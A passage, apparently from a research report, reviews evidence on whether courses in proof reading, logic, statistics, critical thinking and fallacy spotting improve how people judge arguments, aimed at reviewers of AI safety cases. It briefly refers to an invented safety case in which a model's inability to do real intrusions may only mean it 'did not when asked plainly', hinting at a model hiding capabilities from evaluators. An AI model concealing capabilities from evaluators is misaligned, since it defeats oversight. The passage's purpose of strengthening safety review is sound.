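In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates to this training or to reading about the history of right-angled triangles. All the students then studied a new proof, explained it aloud line by line and took a test on it. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others 14.2, a gap of almost one standard deviation (d = 0.95; this d is not the sensitivity measure d′). The trained students also gave nearly twice as many explanations that drew on a definition or theorem the proof had not stated.

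A second experiment, with usable eye-tracking data from 28 students, found that training made students shift between lines more often, which is closer to how mathematicians read. The third took place in ordinary calculus lectures with 107 first-year students, half of whom worked through a booklet on time management instead of the training. The gain was smaller than in the first experiment, at d = 0.41 straight after training, and was still 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later. The lectures are probably the better guide to what a course would achieve, because in the first experiment the researchers had told the trained students to use their training while they explained the proof.

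However, all three experiments measured comprehension. The test questions covered what terms meant, why one line followed from another and how the argument fitted together, but not whether the proof was valid. Someone reading for comprehension can assume that every line has a good reason and try to find it. When a line is false, this habit might help the reader discover that there is no good reason, but it might also do harm if the reader invents one and moves on. Hodds and colleagues cite Renkl (2002), who argued that the explanations people give themselves are often faulty.

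Hodds and colleagues suggest that students can reason correctly about proofs but overlook errors because they do not read thoroughly. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly. A direct test would give trained and untrained readers a mixture of valid and invalid proofs and compare their hit rates and false-alarm rates. Trials that train people to validate proofs and score them this way are hard to find.

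Ordinary teaching does not necessarily help. Hodds and colleagues describe a study by Segal (2000), who followed students through their first year of university mathematics. The students learned not to accept a few examples as a proof. But they also became more willing to accept two arguments that used general notation and looked deductive, one valid and one invalid. They had learned what a proof looks like, which shifted their response bias but did not help them tell the two arguments apart.

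The Seldens proposed practice on real student proofs, followed by small-group discussion. They noted that faulty proofs in textbooks usually contain a single, carefully planted error, while real student attempts are messier.

### Proofs written by AI

Most of the proofs in these experiments fit on one screen. Proofs of new research results are often far longer, and AI systems have begun to write them. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports that AI companies are using their models to work on unsolved problems. A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, is a local slip, the type of mistake the Seldens' students were best at noticing, but in a long proof it may be one symbol among many thousands.

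AI systems also catch some of their own mistakes. The mathematician Vince Vatter describes a GPT-5-generation version of ChatGPT that wrote a flawed proof, found the flaw when it double-checked, failed to repair it, and then started again with a different approach that worked. Self-checking improves accuracy, but it may also make the human reader's job harder, because the errors the model misses are probably less obvious than the ones it catches.

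Some mathematicians have set their own tests because they were frustrated by companies that claimed results without showing how their systems had reached them. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026) describes First Proof, in which leading academics gave AI systems a week to solve new problems related to the academics' own research. Because the problems are new, the systems can't copy answers from their training data, but somebody still has to decide whether the proofs are correct.

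### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that can take over much of that work. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows fixed rules of logic.

Lean replaces the human judgement that the students found hard. An author must state every reason that the program's automated routines can't supply. Lean would reject the proof about primes at line 3, which the author could not prove because it is false. It would reject a proof with a sign error in the same way. Fatigue, an author's fame and an elegant layout have no effect on its checking.

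But it checks a proof only against the formal statement that someone has typed in, and a person has to judge whether that statement says what was meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to state that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. These two versions look much alike:

- *Intended:* For every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that p is prime and p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
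- *Mistaken:* For every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that, if p is prime, then p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.

The mistaken version has almost no mathematical content. One can prove it by choosing any even number greater than both N and 2. That number is not prime, so the part beginning with "if" is automatically true. Lean would accept the proof because it is correct, but it proves a different statement from the intended one. The mistaken version would still be provable if "remainder 1" were changed to "remainder 0", although no prime is a multiple of 4.

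Definitions can cause the same trouble. By convention in Lean, any number divided by zero equals zero, and 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). If an author overlooks these conventions, a statement may not mean what the author intended. An author can also add an unproved assumption, so a careful reader asks Lean to list the assumptions a theorem depends on.

A reader who trusts Lean still has much less to read, because they can skip a hundred-page proof and concentrate on the theorem and its definitions, which may take up a page. But they need to notice when an argument establishes something other than the claim at issue, a skill the Seldens' students lacked when they approved a proof of the converse. The experiments on proof reading provide little evidence of how well people do this with formal statements, since their participants read ordinary mathematical prose.

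People also still make other judgements. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, suggests in The Washington Post that mathematicians may come to spend more time choosing research directions and judging the depth and significance of ideas.

The gap between the formal statement and what was meant is wider in safety arguments than in mathematics, because the premises of a safety argument are claims about the world. In the invented case of the practice intrusions, a proof assistant would accept the argument once someone added the premise that makes it valid. It could not detect that the premise was false, or that "cannot" in the formal statement stood for "did not when asked plainly". Formal notation can show a reviewer exactly which premises a safety case's conclusion needs, but the reviewer still has to find out whether they are true.

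## Do courses in logic, statistics and critical thinking improve the judging of arguments?

The proof-reading course that taught students to explain each line took 20 minutes, whereas people who review technical arguments for a living have usually had years of more general teaching. Their universities expected this teaching to help them reason about almost anything. Psychologists use the term "formal discipline" for the idea that learning abstract rules in one subject improves thinking in others. Plato recommended arithmetic to statesmen on these grounds. According to *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988), psychologists abandoned the idea early in the twentieth century, after Edward Thorndike found that practice at one task barely helped with slightly different ones. For example, learning to estimate the areas of some rectangles did little to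 help people with rectangles of another size and shape.

In the 1980s Richard Nisbett, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and several colleagues reopened the question. They tested the effects of training in logic, training in statistics and whole graduate programmes, and found that the effects differed greatly.

### Forty hours of logic

Four cards lie on a table, showing A, B, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on the front and a number on the back. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on the front, there is an even number on the back"?

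The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows an even number behind a consonant. Few people get this right. In 1986 Patricia Cheng, Nisbett and two colleagues tested whether training in logic helps with this puzzle, known as the selection task. According to Lehman and colleagues, neither an intensive training session nor an entire logic course improved performance. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, report that the teaching lasted 40 hours and covered the rules needed to solve the puzzle.

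Brief instruction in how obligations work did help. In one problem of this kind, the reader plays a health official at Manila airport who must check that every passenger entering the country has been inoculated against cholera. The official needs to look at the forms of passengers who are entering and of passengers who have not been inoculated. The problem has the same structure as the card puzzle, with "entering" in place of the vowel, but it draws on a kind of rule that people already use.

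The selection task may be a poor test of a logic course. Attridge and Inglis report that researchers have questioned whether it measures this sort of reasoning, especially when it is set in a story. It also asks people to choose what evidence to collect, whereas a reviewer mostly judges conclusions someone else has drawn. Results on other tests look better. Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, compared a conventional undergraduate logic course with one built around a graphical computer program, and found significant transfer from the courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems.

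### Four inferences from one "if"

People can draw four types of inference from a conditional statement such as "if the model can carry out a real intrusion, it will complete the practice tasks". Two are valid and two are invalid. The last column shows roughly what share of people draw each type, as Attridge and Inglis report from tests about letters and numbers.

| Inference | Example | Valid? | Drawn by |
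|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It can carry out a real intrusion, so it will complete the tasks. | Yes | 100% |
| Modus tollens | It did not complete the tasks, so it cannot carry out a real intrusion. | Yes | 60% |
| Affirming the consequent | It completed the tasks, so it can carry out a real intrusion. | No | 75% |
| Denying the antecedent | It cannot carry out a real intrusion, so it will not complete the tasks. | No | 55% |

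Whether teaching improves logical reasoning depends on what the test includes. Attridge and Inglis followed English sixth-formers, aged about 16, through a year of either advanced mathematics or English literature. The students had chosen their own subjects, and 44 mathematics students and 38 literature students took a 32-question test both times it was given. The mathematics course taught no logic, and only one of 929 questions in recent exams contained an explicit "if … then".

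The mathematics students' reasoning changed more than the literature students', even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. They moved towards treating an "if" statement as irrelevant unless its first part is true. Someone who reads "if" that way accepts modus ponens and tends to reject the other three inferences. That makes them better at rejecting the two invalid inferences but worse at accepting modus tollens, which is valid. A test made up only of invalid inferences would show just the improvement, although part of the change is a general reluctance to draw conclusions. A Mathematical Association of America review of a later book by the same two researchers describes the benefit of studying mathematics narrowly, as helping students reject invalid inferences.

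Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, also tested students on a formal logic course, using a more sophisticated measure than the selection task. Students who had studied logic before improved significantly, but beginners did not. The study did not randomly assign previous experience, so the experienced students may have had more aptitude for logic. But if their earlier exposure made the difference, a single course may be too little for most people, which would also fit the 1986 result.

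The invented safety case, with its 40 failed practice intrusions, relies on modus tollens. Its flaw is a false premise, so a reviewer who rejected it out of the mathematicians' habit of rejecting modus tollens would reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

### A lucky fortnight

The Michigan group got much better results with statistics. One of their problems is about batting averages in baseball. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat that produce a hit. After two weeks of the season, the leading batter usually has an average of about .450, but no one has ever finished a season that high. The problem is to explain why.

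Many people say that pitchers try harder against a player on a hot streak, or that the pressure gets to him. A statistical answer needs neither story. Suppose 100 players are all equally good, each with a 30% chance of a hit, and each has batted 50 times. The expected number of hits is 15, with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 3.2

In that case about one player in 80 will have 23 hits or more, an average above .450, by luck alone. Among 100 players, there will probably be one with such an average at the top of the table. After 500 turns at bat, the standard deviation of a player's average has shrunk from 6.5 percentage points to about 2, so .450 is more than seven standard deviations above his expected average. His average falls without his getting worse, because the newspapers picked him out when he had been lucky, and luck evens out in a larger sample.

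The same reasoning applies when a developer takes the ten prompts on which a model behaved worst, adjusts the model, and reports that it now behaves better on those ten. If the model's behaviour varies from run to run, some improvement was likely even without the adjustment.

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, put the batting question to 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at Michigan. An interviewer telephoned them and said she was conducting a survey of opinions on sport, so that they wouldn't know the call had anything to do with the course. The researchers chose at random whom to call in the first week of term and whom in the last. Statistical answers to the batting question rose from 50% in the first week to 70% in the last. On a similar question, about why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse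 in his second year, they rose from 16% to 37%.

Few studies of teaching keep the test so separate from the classroom. But the study had no comparison group taking a different course, so other things the students learned that term may have contributed to the result. The course also made no difference on two of the four questions. One of these asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance, and it was the question most like a reviewer's work.

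A laboratory experiment by the same team tested whether trained people apply a rule only where it fits. The researchers randomly assigned 347 adults and high-school pupils, in small groups, to no lesson or to one of several versions of a lesson lasting up to 25 minutes. The fullest version explained why large samples are more reliable than small ones, demonstrated this with coloured gumballs drawn from an urn, and worked through three examples. Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems. Untrained people gave statistical answers to 42% of the problems that called for them, compared with 64% for people who had the full lesson. A group that received only a one-sentence reminder of the principle scored 44%, so the full lesson did more than remind people of what they already knew.

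Fong and colleagues also counted false alarms, which the *BMJ* trial of peer reviewers could not do. On seven problems, complaining that the sample was too small would have been a mistake. Few people made this complaint on four of them, but on the other three, about 10% of untrained people and 16% of trained people did. Combined with the share of statistical answers in the same groups (43% and 58%), these rates give a sensitivity of roughly 1.1 without training and 1.2 with it. So on the three problems where the rule was most tempting to misuse, training mostly made people more willing to apply it. On the other four, training increased correct uses with little or no increase in false alarms.

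The hardest part seems to be noticing that a statistical principle is relevant. In another experiment, people explained why a traveller who loves a restaurant on the first visit is usually disappointed on the second. Only 5% of students who had not studied statistics mentioned chance. When the story had the traveller choose dishes by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% did. Among research scientists with extensive statistical training, 80% recognised the role of chance without the pencil detail, although they differed from the students in many other ways. A safety case is unlikely to include such an obvious cue to chance, and its author has a strong incentive to present a run of good results as a property of the system.

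### Two years of graduate school

Several years in a discipline that depends on statistics might help much more than a single term of statistics. Lehman and colleagues tested 77 law, 87 medical, 24 psychology and 18 chemistry graduate students at Michigan at the start of their first year and again at the start of their third. Because the students had chosen their fields, each discipline served as a comparison for the others. Almost everyone still enrolled took the second test. Separate groups who took the test twice within about six weeks did not improve, so familiarity with the test probably doesn't explain the gains.

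The questions were short and multiple-choice. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen 12% since the chief took office, and the student must pick the fact that would most weaken this defense. The correct answer is that crime fell 18% in the two most comparable cities nearby.

Psychology students improved dramatically on questions like these and on the statistical ones. Medical students improved substantially, but law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. The researchers attribute the difference to what students practise in each field. Medical students at Michigan constantly discussed uncertain diagnoses and misleading test results, whereas chemistry students spent their first years studying causes that nearly always produce their effects.

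A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, supports this explanation. The researchers compared first-year students with a separate group of third-year students, and split psychology into its social and natural-science branches.

| Correct answers on statistics and research methods | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Social, clinical and similar branches of psychology | 40.5% | 64.2% |
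| Natural-science branches of psychology | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Chemistry | 29.0% | 33.8% |

Both groups of psychologists learn the rules formally, but only the first applies them daily to ordinary human affairs. The difference between the groups is based on a small sample (17 natural-science students across the two years), and the researchers warn against relying on it.

Law students improved in one area, the selection task and similar problems, where a logic course had failed to help. Medical and psychology students improved there too. Lehman and colleagues think that law school drills people in reasoning about permissions and obligations, which leads them to the right answer.

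The fourth part of the test, in the style of graduate admissions exams, covered recognising arguments, evaluating evidence and spotting analogies. From its description, it comes closest to testing how well people judge arguments in general. Students in all four fields improved on it by 4% to 14% over the two years, with no reliable difference between fields. The large gains came only on particular kinds of mistake that a discipline had taught its students to look for.

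### Classes in critical thinking

Critical-thinking courses directly teach the general skill of judging arguments. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 results from studies, some randomised and some not, that compared such teaching with a control condition. On standardised tests, the average advantage was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Teaching worked better when it included discussion, realistic problems and mentoring. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) estimated that students gain about 0.59 standard deviations over a college education. Some of that gain may not be due to college, because the estimate has no matched comparison group of people who didn't attend, and young adults in demanding work also improve at verbal reasoning.

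Averages like these don't show what happens in any one class. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied two classes at a large American state university that taught five rules of reasoning, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who eats chocolate, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Most students see the problem at once and commit to the rule. For the rest of the semester, they worked on harder cases, mixed so that nobody could tell in advance which rule applied. If a student with firm views on capital punishment forgot the rule when discussing it, the teacher would point back to the easy case and let the student notice the inconsistency.

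The researchers compared 113 students in these classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy courses. Students had chosen their own courses. At the start and end of the semester, both groups read the same short arguments and rated how much reason the stated facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). The researchers included two reasonable arguments to check whether trained students had just become harder to convince.

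| Argument | Trained: before | Trained: after | Others: before | Others: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: crime fell after a new law, so the law worked | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Flawed: ignores that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Flawed: continues a plan because of money or effort already spent | 5.4 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Flawed: ignores better alternatives | 5.4 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
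| Reasonable: argument about a cause | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Reasonable: argument for a course of action | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Students' performance on the fifth rule, which concerns the gambler's belief that a run of bad luck must soon end, did not change significantly, probably because they already did well.

Before the class, the trained group had rated the flawed causal argument slightly higher than the reasonable one. Dividing the gap between two ratings by their spread gives a rough counterpart of d′. This measure rose from about −0.1 to 0.8 for the causal pair, and from 0.4 to 2.1 for the pair about courses of action, in which the flawed argument ignores better alternatives. These are very large gains in discrimination, but each was measured with one flawed argument and one sound one.

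Sixteen months later, the researchers sent everyone new questions. Only 94 students replied, 28 of them trained. The trained students still rated the four flawed arguments between 1.1 and 2.6 points lower than the others. They also rated the two reasonable ones about half a point lower, so the training may also have made them more suspicious of arguments in general. One of the researchers had taught the classes. The follow-up also used the familiar layout of a few facts and a conclusion, so former students who recognised it would know what kind of thinking to apply.

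There is less randomised evidence on this sort of teaching. Simonovic, Vione and colleagues (2023), in *It is not what you think it is how you think*, randomly assigned 148 British university students to a brief online course or a control group. The course covered common errors, with examples from fake news and social media, and gave practice in evaluating arguments. Afterwards the trained students did better on a test that compares people's ratings of argument strength with experts' ratings. Because the control group only took the tests, some of the benefit could have come from extra effort or from knowing what the researchers hoped to see.

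Argument mapping is probably the teaching method that most resembles work on a safety case. Students draw an argument as a diagram that links each claim to the reasons for it. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a 12-week seminar in which undergraduates used software to map excerpts from contemporary philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. Before and after the seminar, they took logical-reasoning sections from the American law school admission test, which contain short passages with questions about, for instance, what an argument assumes or where it goes wrong. Seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group. They had not been randomly assigned, and the seminar combined mapping with small classes and a great deal of feedback, so mapping may explain only part of the gain.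 Still, the students improved on material quite different from the dense professional prose they had practised on.

### What the successful courses had in common

Training transferred most often when people already partly knew the rule. People have some sense that one visit to a restaurant is weak evidence of its quality, and Fong and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that almost no untrained person could solve. Bishop's classes started with cases that students got right without help. People have a much weaker everyday grasp of the abstract logic of "if", and 40 hours of instruction in it helped less than a short lesson on obligations.

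Several of these courses also varied the practice. Social psychologists and medical students met the same few principles in different settings, and the critical-thinking students never knew which rule would come next. This suits the difficulty seen in the restaurant problem, since people who can apply a rule when told to may still fail to notice when it applies. Feedback was a large part of both Bishop's classes and the mapping seminar. The gumball lesson worked without anyone correcting the learners' answers, so feedback can't be essential for teaching something as simple as sample size. For subtler flaws, nobody has separated the effect of feedback from that of practice.

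None of these studies tested people on a long technical argument. Their problems ranged from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and most contained a single flaw of a type the course had covered. Bishop and colleagues told students to assume that the stated facts were true. That is sensible in a test of reasoning, but checking the facts is a large part of a safety reviewer's job. In a hundred-page document, the crime figures and the information about neighbouring cities may be forty pages apart, or the document may not mention the neighbouring cities at all.

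A reviewer with good statistical training is therefore more likely to object when a safety case relies on ten runs that happened to go well, or attributes an improvement to a new safeguard when it had other causes. It would be reasonable to require such training of anyone who judges test results. There is no evidence in this research that it would help them notice that a refusal had been counted as a failure, unless a teacher had already shown them several mistakes of that kind in different contexts.

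## Does practice at spotting fallacies make people more accurate or only more suspicious?

A fallacy is a named, common pattern of bad reasoning, such as the straw man, misstating an opponent's argument to make it easier to attack. Some course designers claim to teach people to recognise several fallacies in under an hour, which would suit reviewers who don't have time for a semester-long course. But someone who has just spent half an hour looking for fallacies may start to see them where there are none. Most tests of this training were poorly designed to detect that problem.

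### Names, examples and feedback

In a typical lesson, learners read a description of each fallacy and an example with an explanation of what is wrong. They then practise on new examples and find out straight away whether each answer was right.

Motz, Fyfe and colleagues, in *A Scalable, Versatile Approach for Improving Critical Thinking Skills*, tested how much the practice adds. In one exercise, a man treats 100 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder by having them watch animal cartoons while keeping perfectly still. Six months later their symptoms have declined, and he concludes that the therapy works. Learners choose from six named fallacies or answer that there is none. The correct answer here is "lack of control", because the children might have improved without the therapy.

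All 253 participants, recruited online, read about the six fallacies and tried seven questions. The researchers then randomly assigned 81 of them to a further session with 28 scenarios like the one about Douglas, which typically took 37 minutes. The rest either practised ordinary psychology questions or had no second session. On a six-item test before any training, participants got only 2.4 items fully right on average, although 85% had described themselves as skilled at critical thinking. After training, the fallacy-practice group improved by 1.33 items, compared with 0.46 and 0.41 for the other two groups.

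Participants had to explain in their own words what was wrong with each conclusion. An answer counted only if it named the main problem and nothing less relevant, so listing every conceivable objection would not have helped, although it could have in the *BMJ* trial of peer reviewers. But every conclusion in the test was flawed, so the test did not measure whether participants could still recognise a sound conclusion after the exercises, which had included some.

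Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, tested students on 12 fallacious arguments and three sound ones, but included the sound ones only as filler and did not score them. They randomly assigned 116 German undergraduates to read a half-hour text on five fallacies or a similar text on fake news. The fallacy text gave students two or three questions to ask about each type of argument. For a slippery slope, where one step supposedly leads to disaster through a chain of others, students could ask what evidence shows that each step will follow. About a week later, the fallacy group scored more than one standard deviation higher (d = 1.07) at spotting and explaining fallacies.

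The fallacy lesson may even have encouraged students to reject too much. At the start, students were given five arguments and had to tick the fallacious ones. All five were fallacious, but only three of the 58 students ticked them all. The exercise showed students that they had something to learn, but it also rewarded anyone who objected to everything.

Hruschka and Appel then asked both groups to rate the accuracy of six real and six fake news stories. The fallacy group was no better than the fake-news group at telling them apart, and rated both kinds as slightly more accurate. The higher ratings are mildly reassuring about suspicion, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the fallacy lesson left students' trust in news unchanged or reduced it less than the other lesson did.

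### Tests with sound arguments in them

Psychologists at a German university offered students two online trainings of about an hour each. One taught them to identify the parts of an argument, such as the claim and the reasons for it. The other taught them to judge whether the reasons supported the claim, using 42 practice arguments, 32 of them sound. The test of judgement contained ten sound arguments and five flawed ones, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 33%.

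The 29 students who completed both trainings took them in different orders. Those who started with the training on judging arguments improved by about 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Those who started with the training on the parts of an argument got 7 points worse at judging arguments, then gained 14 points after the judgement training. That gain was statistically significant, but half of it only made up for the earlier loss, and the students had seen the same test questions a month before. The researchers did not report scores for sound and flawed arguments separately. Still, greater suspicion alone should have lowered overall scores, because the test contained twice as many sound arguments as flawed ones.

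*Mastering critical thinking skills is strongly associated with the ability to recognize…* (2025) reports a much larger randomised trial of related training, with 945 participants, that found no benefit. Some participants watched short videos on ideas such as correlation, experimental control and the credibility of sources. The videos improved neither their grasp of these ideas nor their ability to tell accurate tweets from inaccurate ones. Before the trial, people who understood the ideas better had also been better at recognising misinformation (a correlation of 0.43), so the ideas seemed worth teaching. But the videos included no practice or feedback. The score for judging tweets also combined accurate and inaccurate ones, so if the videos made people more suspicious, gains on inaccurate tweets could have cancelled losses on accurate ones and hidden the change.

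Practice and feedback did not guarantee better evaluation of arguments either. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, describes a brief computer-based course on common biases, with eight practice tasks and detailed feedback. In the first experiment, with 149 students, the course improved their performance on a test of rational thinking. They also got better at evaluating arguments, but only as much as a control group that had learned a reading strategy. Preliminary results from 108 students in a second experiment show the same pattern. The summary does not report results separately for sound and flawed arguments.

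### How a reanalysis separates accuracy from suspicion

The best evidence on suspicion comes from games about misinformation. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players pose as producers of fake news and try to gain followers with techniques such as conspiracy theories and emotional language. Its designers compare it to a vaccine because a weakened dose of misinformation is supposed to protect players against real misinformation. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19.

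Most trials of these games asked people to rate the reliability of true and fake headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing. Researchers looked mainly at whether the average rating of fake headlines fell, which can be misleading. Suppose a player rates two true headlines 6 and 4, and two fake ones 5 and 2. After the game, every rating drops by one point. The average for the fake headlines has fallen from 3.5 to 2.5, which looks like success, but the player still ranks the four headlines in the same order.

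Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five papers with a method that avoids this mistake. They treated each point on the scale as a possible threshold for believing a headline, and calculated the shares of true and fake headlines rated at or above it. Plotting one share against the other at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who separates true headlines from fake ones perfectly.

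The AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half. The invented example has four pairs of one true and one fake headline, and the true headline is rated higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75 both before and after the game. If only the fake ratings had dropped, to 3 and 1, the AUC would have risen to 1. Unlike d′, the AUC does not depend on the assumption that impressions follow bell curves.

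A separate measure of caution runs from −1, for someone who believes everything, to 1, for someone who believes nothing. In three of the trials, researchers had randomly assigned people to play *Bad News* or the puzzle game *Tetris*.

| Trial and game | AUC before | AUC after | Caution before | Caution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 people: *Bad News* | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 198 people: *Tetris* | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
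| 118 people: *Bad News* | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| 118 people: *Tetris* | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| 110 people: *Bad News* | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 110 people: *Tetris* | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

None of the changes in AUC was statistically significant, but caution rose significantly among *Bad News* players in all three trials. Researchers in the first trial collected ratings of three true headlines but left the ratings out of their published analysis.

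Across all the experiments, players became more cautious than control groups by 0.41 standard deviations. They were better at telling true from fake by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference well within the range of chance. The largest study, with 13,564 players, showed a small gain in this ability, but it was the early test that used heavily reported true headlines, which players already rated 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game.

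### Replications and a reply

Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the 198-person trial with more true items. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that playing the game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.51. The 353 participants got no better at telling true tweets from false ones. In a later experiment with 150 people of Indian nationality, Seabrooke and colleagues found no significant change in either caution or the ability to tell true from false. An earlier Indian study had found a sizeable gain in that ability, but it used one set of headlines for everyone before the game and another for everyone afterwards, and the second set may have been easier.

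Supporters of the games have since replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They conclude that both games and videos consistently improve discrimination without making people more suspicious. One of the analysts, Sander van der Linden, helped develop *Bad News*, and Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the supporters ran the experiments themselves. Some of the videos teach people about false dilemmas and personal attacks, so they resemble ordinary fallacy training.

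A small real gain in discrimination would fit most of these results. The estimate of 0.08 in the first reanalysis is so imprecise that the true advantage could be as high as about 0.4, and Seabrooke and colleagues designed their experiment to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. The findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile. The Canadian teams found a large drop in belief in true tweets, which is hard to explain except as a general loss of trust.

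Even a real gain could be too small to matter to a safety reviewer. Apart from the earlier Indian study, the individual trials of *Bad News* that Seabrooke and colleagues list show gains in discrimination of at most 0.2 standard deviations. In the 198-person trial, AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which is equivalent to d′ rising from about 0.9 to 1.0. A regulator who needs a d′ of 2.7 needs an AUC of about 0.97.

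Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* fails partly because it focuses on the signs of misinformation and gives little practice at recognising true news. Some of those signs, such as polarising language, also occur in reputable newspapers. Reviewers of safety cases would have the same trouble with a rule like "distrust analogies", because sound safety cases use analogies too. A warning sign helps only if it is more common in flawed arguments than in sound ones.

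Feedback on both real and fake news might therefore work better. In some later trials, players did exercises after the game and learned whether their answers were right. The exercises improved discrimination, mainly by helping people recognise real news. In one of these trials, with 882 players, discrimination rose by 0.19 standard deviations and caution fell slightly, the opposite of the usual pattern. But the gains were small, and feedback has not always helped. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) had people learn from examples of news instead of explicit rules. They compared this practice with *Bad News* and with no training in 282 participants, and no group was reliably better at telling true news from fake.

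### Help from a chatbot

People can also get help while they judge an argument, rather than train beforehand. In *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection*, Kutepova and Al-Khatib (2025) asked 60 people to decide unaided whether each of ten short statements contained a fallacy. Another 20 people could ask a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, by then an old model, for hints that did not reveal the answer. The average F1 score, which combines the share of flawed statements caught with the share of objections that were correct, was 0.76 without the chatbot and 0.90 with it.

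F1 is a poor measure of suspicion because it gives no credit for accepting a sound statement. Seven of every ten statements were flawed, so a person who rejected all of them would have scored 0.82, better than the average unaided participant. The published scores for each set of statements can be used to work out how people judged the sound ones.

| | Unaided | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed statements rejected | 72% | 94% |
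| Sound statements rejected | 46% | 37% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.7 | 1.9 |

People with the chatbot were therefore more accurate, not just more suspicious. But they still rejected more than a third of the sound statements, one of which said that online shopping gives people in remote areas access to goods normally sold only in large cities. Participants also asked for more hints on sound statements than on any type of fallacy. Kutepova and Al-Khatib suggest that people may reject a sound argument because they disagree with it.

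The chatbot may not account for all of the improvement. Kutepova and Al-Khatib recruited the two groups separately and limited the chatbot group to people with a strong record on earlier tasks. Participants asked for hints in only 22.5% of cases, and the researchers think the belief that they had AI support may itself have helped participants.

### What it costs to reject too much

In the chatbot experiment, 79% of the objections raised by people working without the chatbot were correct, largely because most of the statements were flawed. If only 20% of the statements had been flawed, 28% of these people's objections would have been correct, compared with 39% for people who used the chatbot. Overly suspicious reviewers can therefore look reliable on a test in which most of the arguments are bad.

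Colleagues would soon stop paying attention to such reviewers. Engineers who spend a week answering an objection, only to find nothing wrong, will probably take the next one less seriously. If seven in ten objections turn out that way, a manager under pressure to release a system has an excuse to overrule the reviewer, even when the reviewer has found a fatal flaw.

Rejecting a sound argument can also do harm directly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that refusing to believe the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines is more dangerous than believing that 5G phone masts cause the disease. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly rejects a safety case may hold back a useful system and, if it was meant to replace an older one with weaker safeguards, leave the older one in use.

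Reviewers could reduce these problems by rating how doubtful each argument looks, as the players rated headlines, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. A board could then demand a second review of a mildly doubtful argument for a dangerous system, but accept a similar one for a minor update. It could also compare the ratings with what later investigation found, to see whether a training course had improved the reviewers' judgement or only made them more suspicious of every argument.

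## Can training remove the biases that make a welcome argument look sound?

Some courses make reviewers more suspicious of every argument. Being more lenient with arguments whose conclusions they like is a different problem. A reviewer might do very well on a test about online shopping or prime numbers and still accept a flawed argument whose conclusion their employer badly wants to be true.

### Belief, myside and confirmation bias

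Consider this syllogism:

- All oak trees are plants.
- Some plants lose their leaves in autumn.
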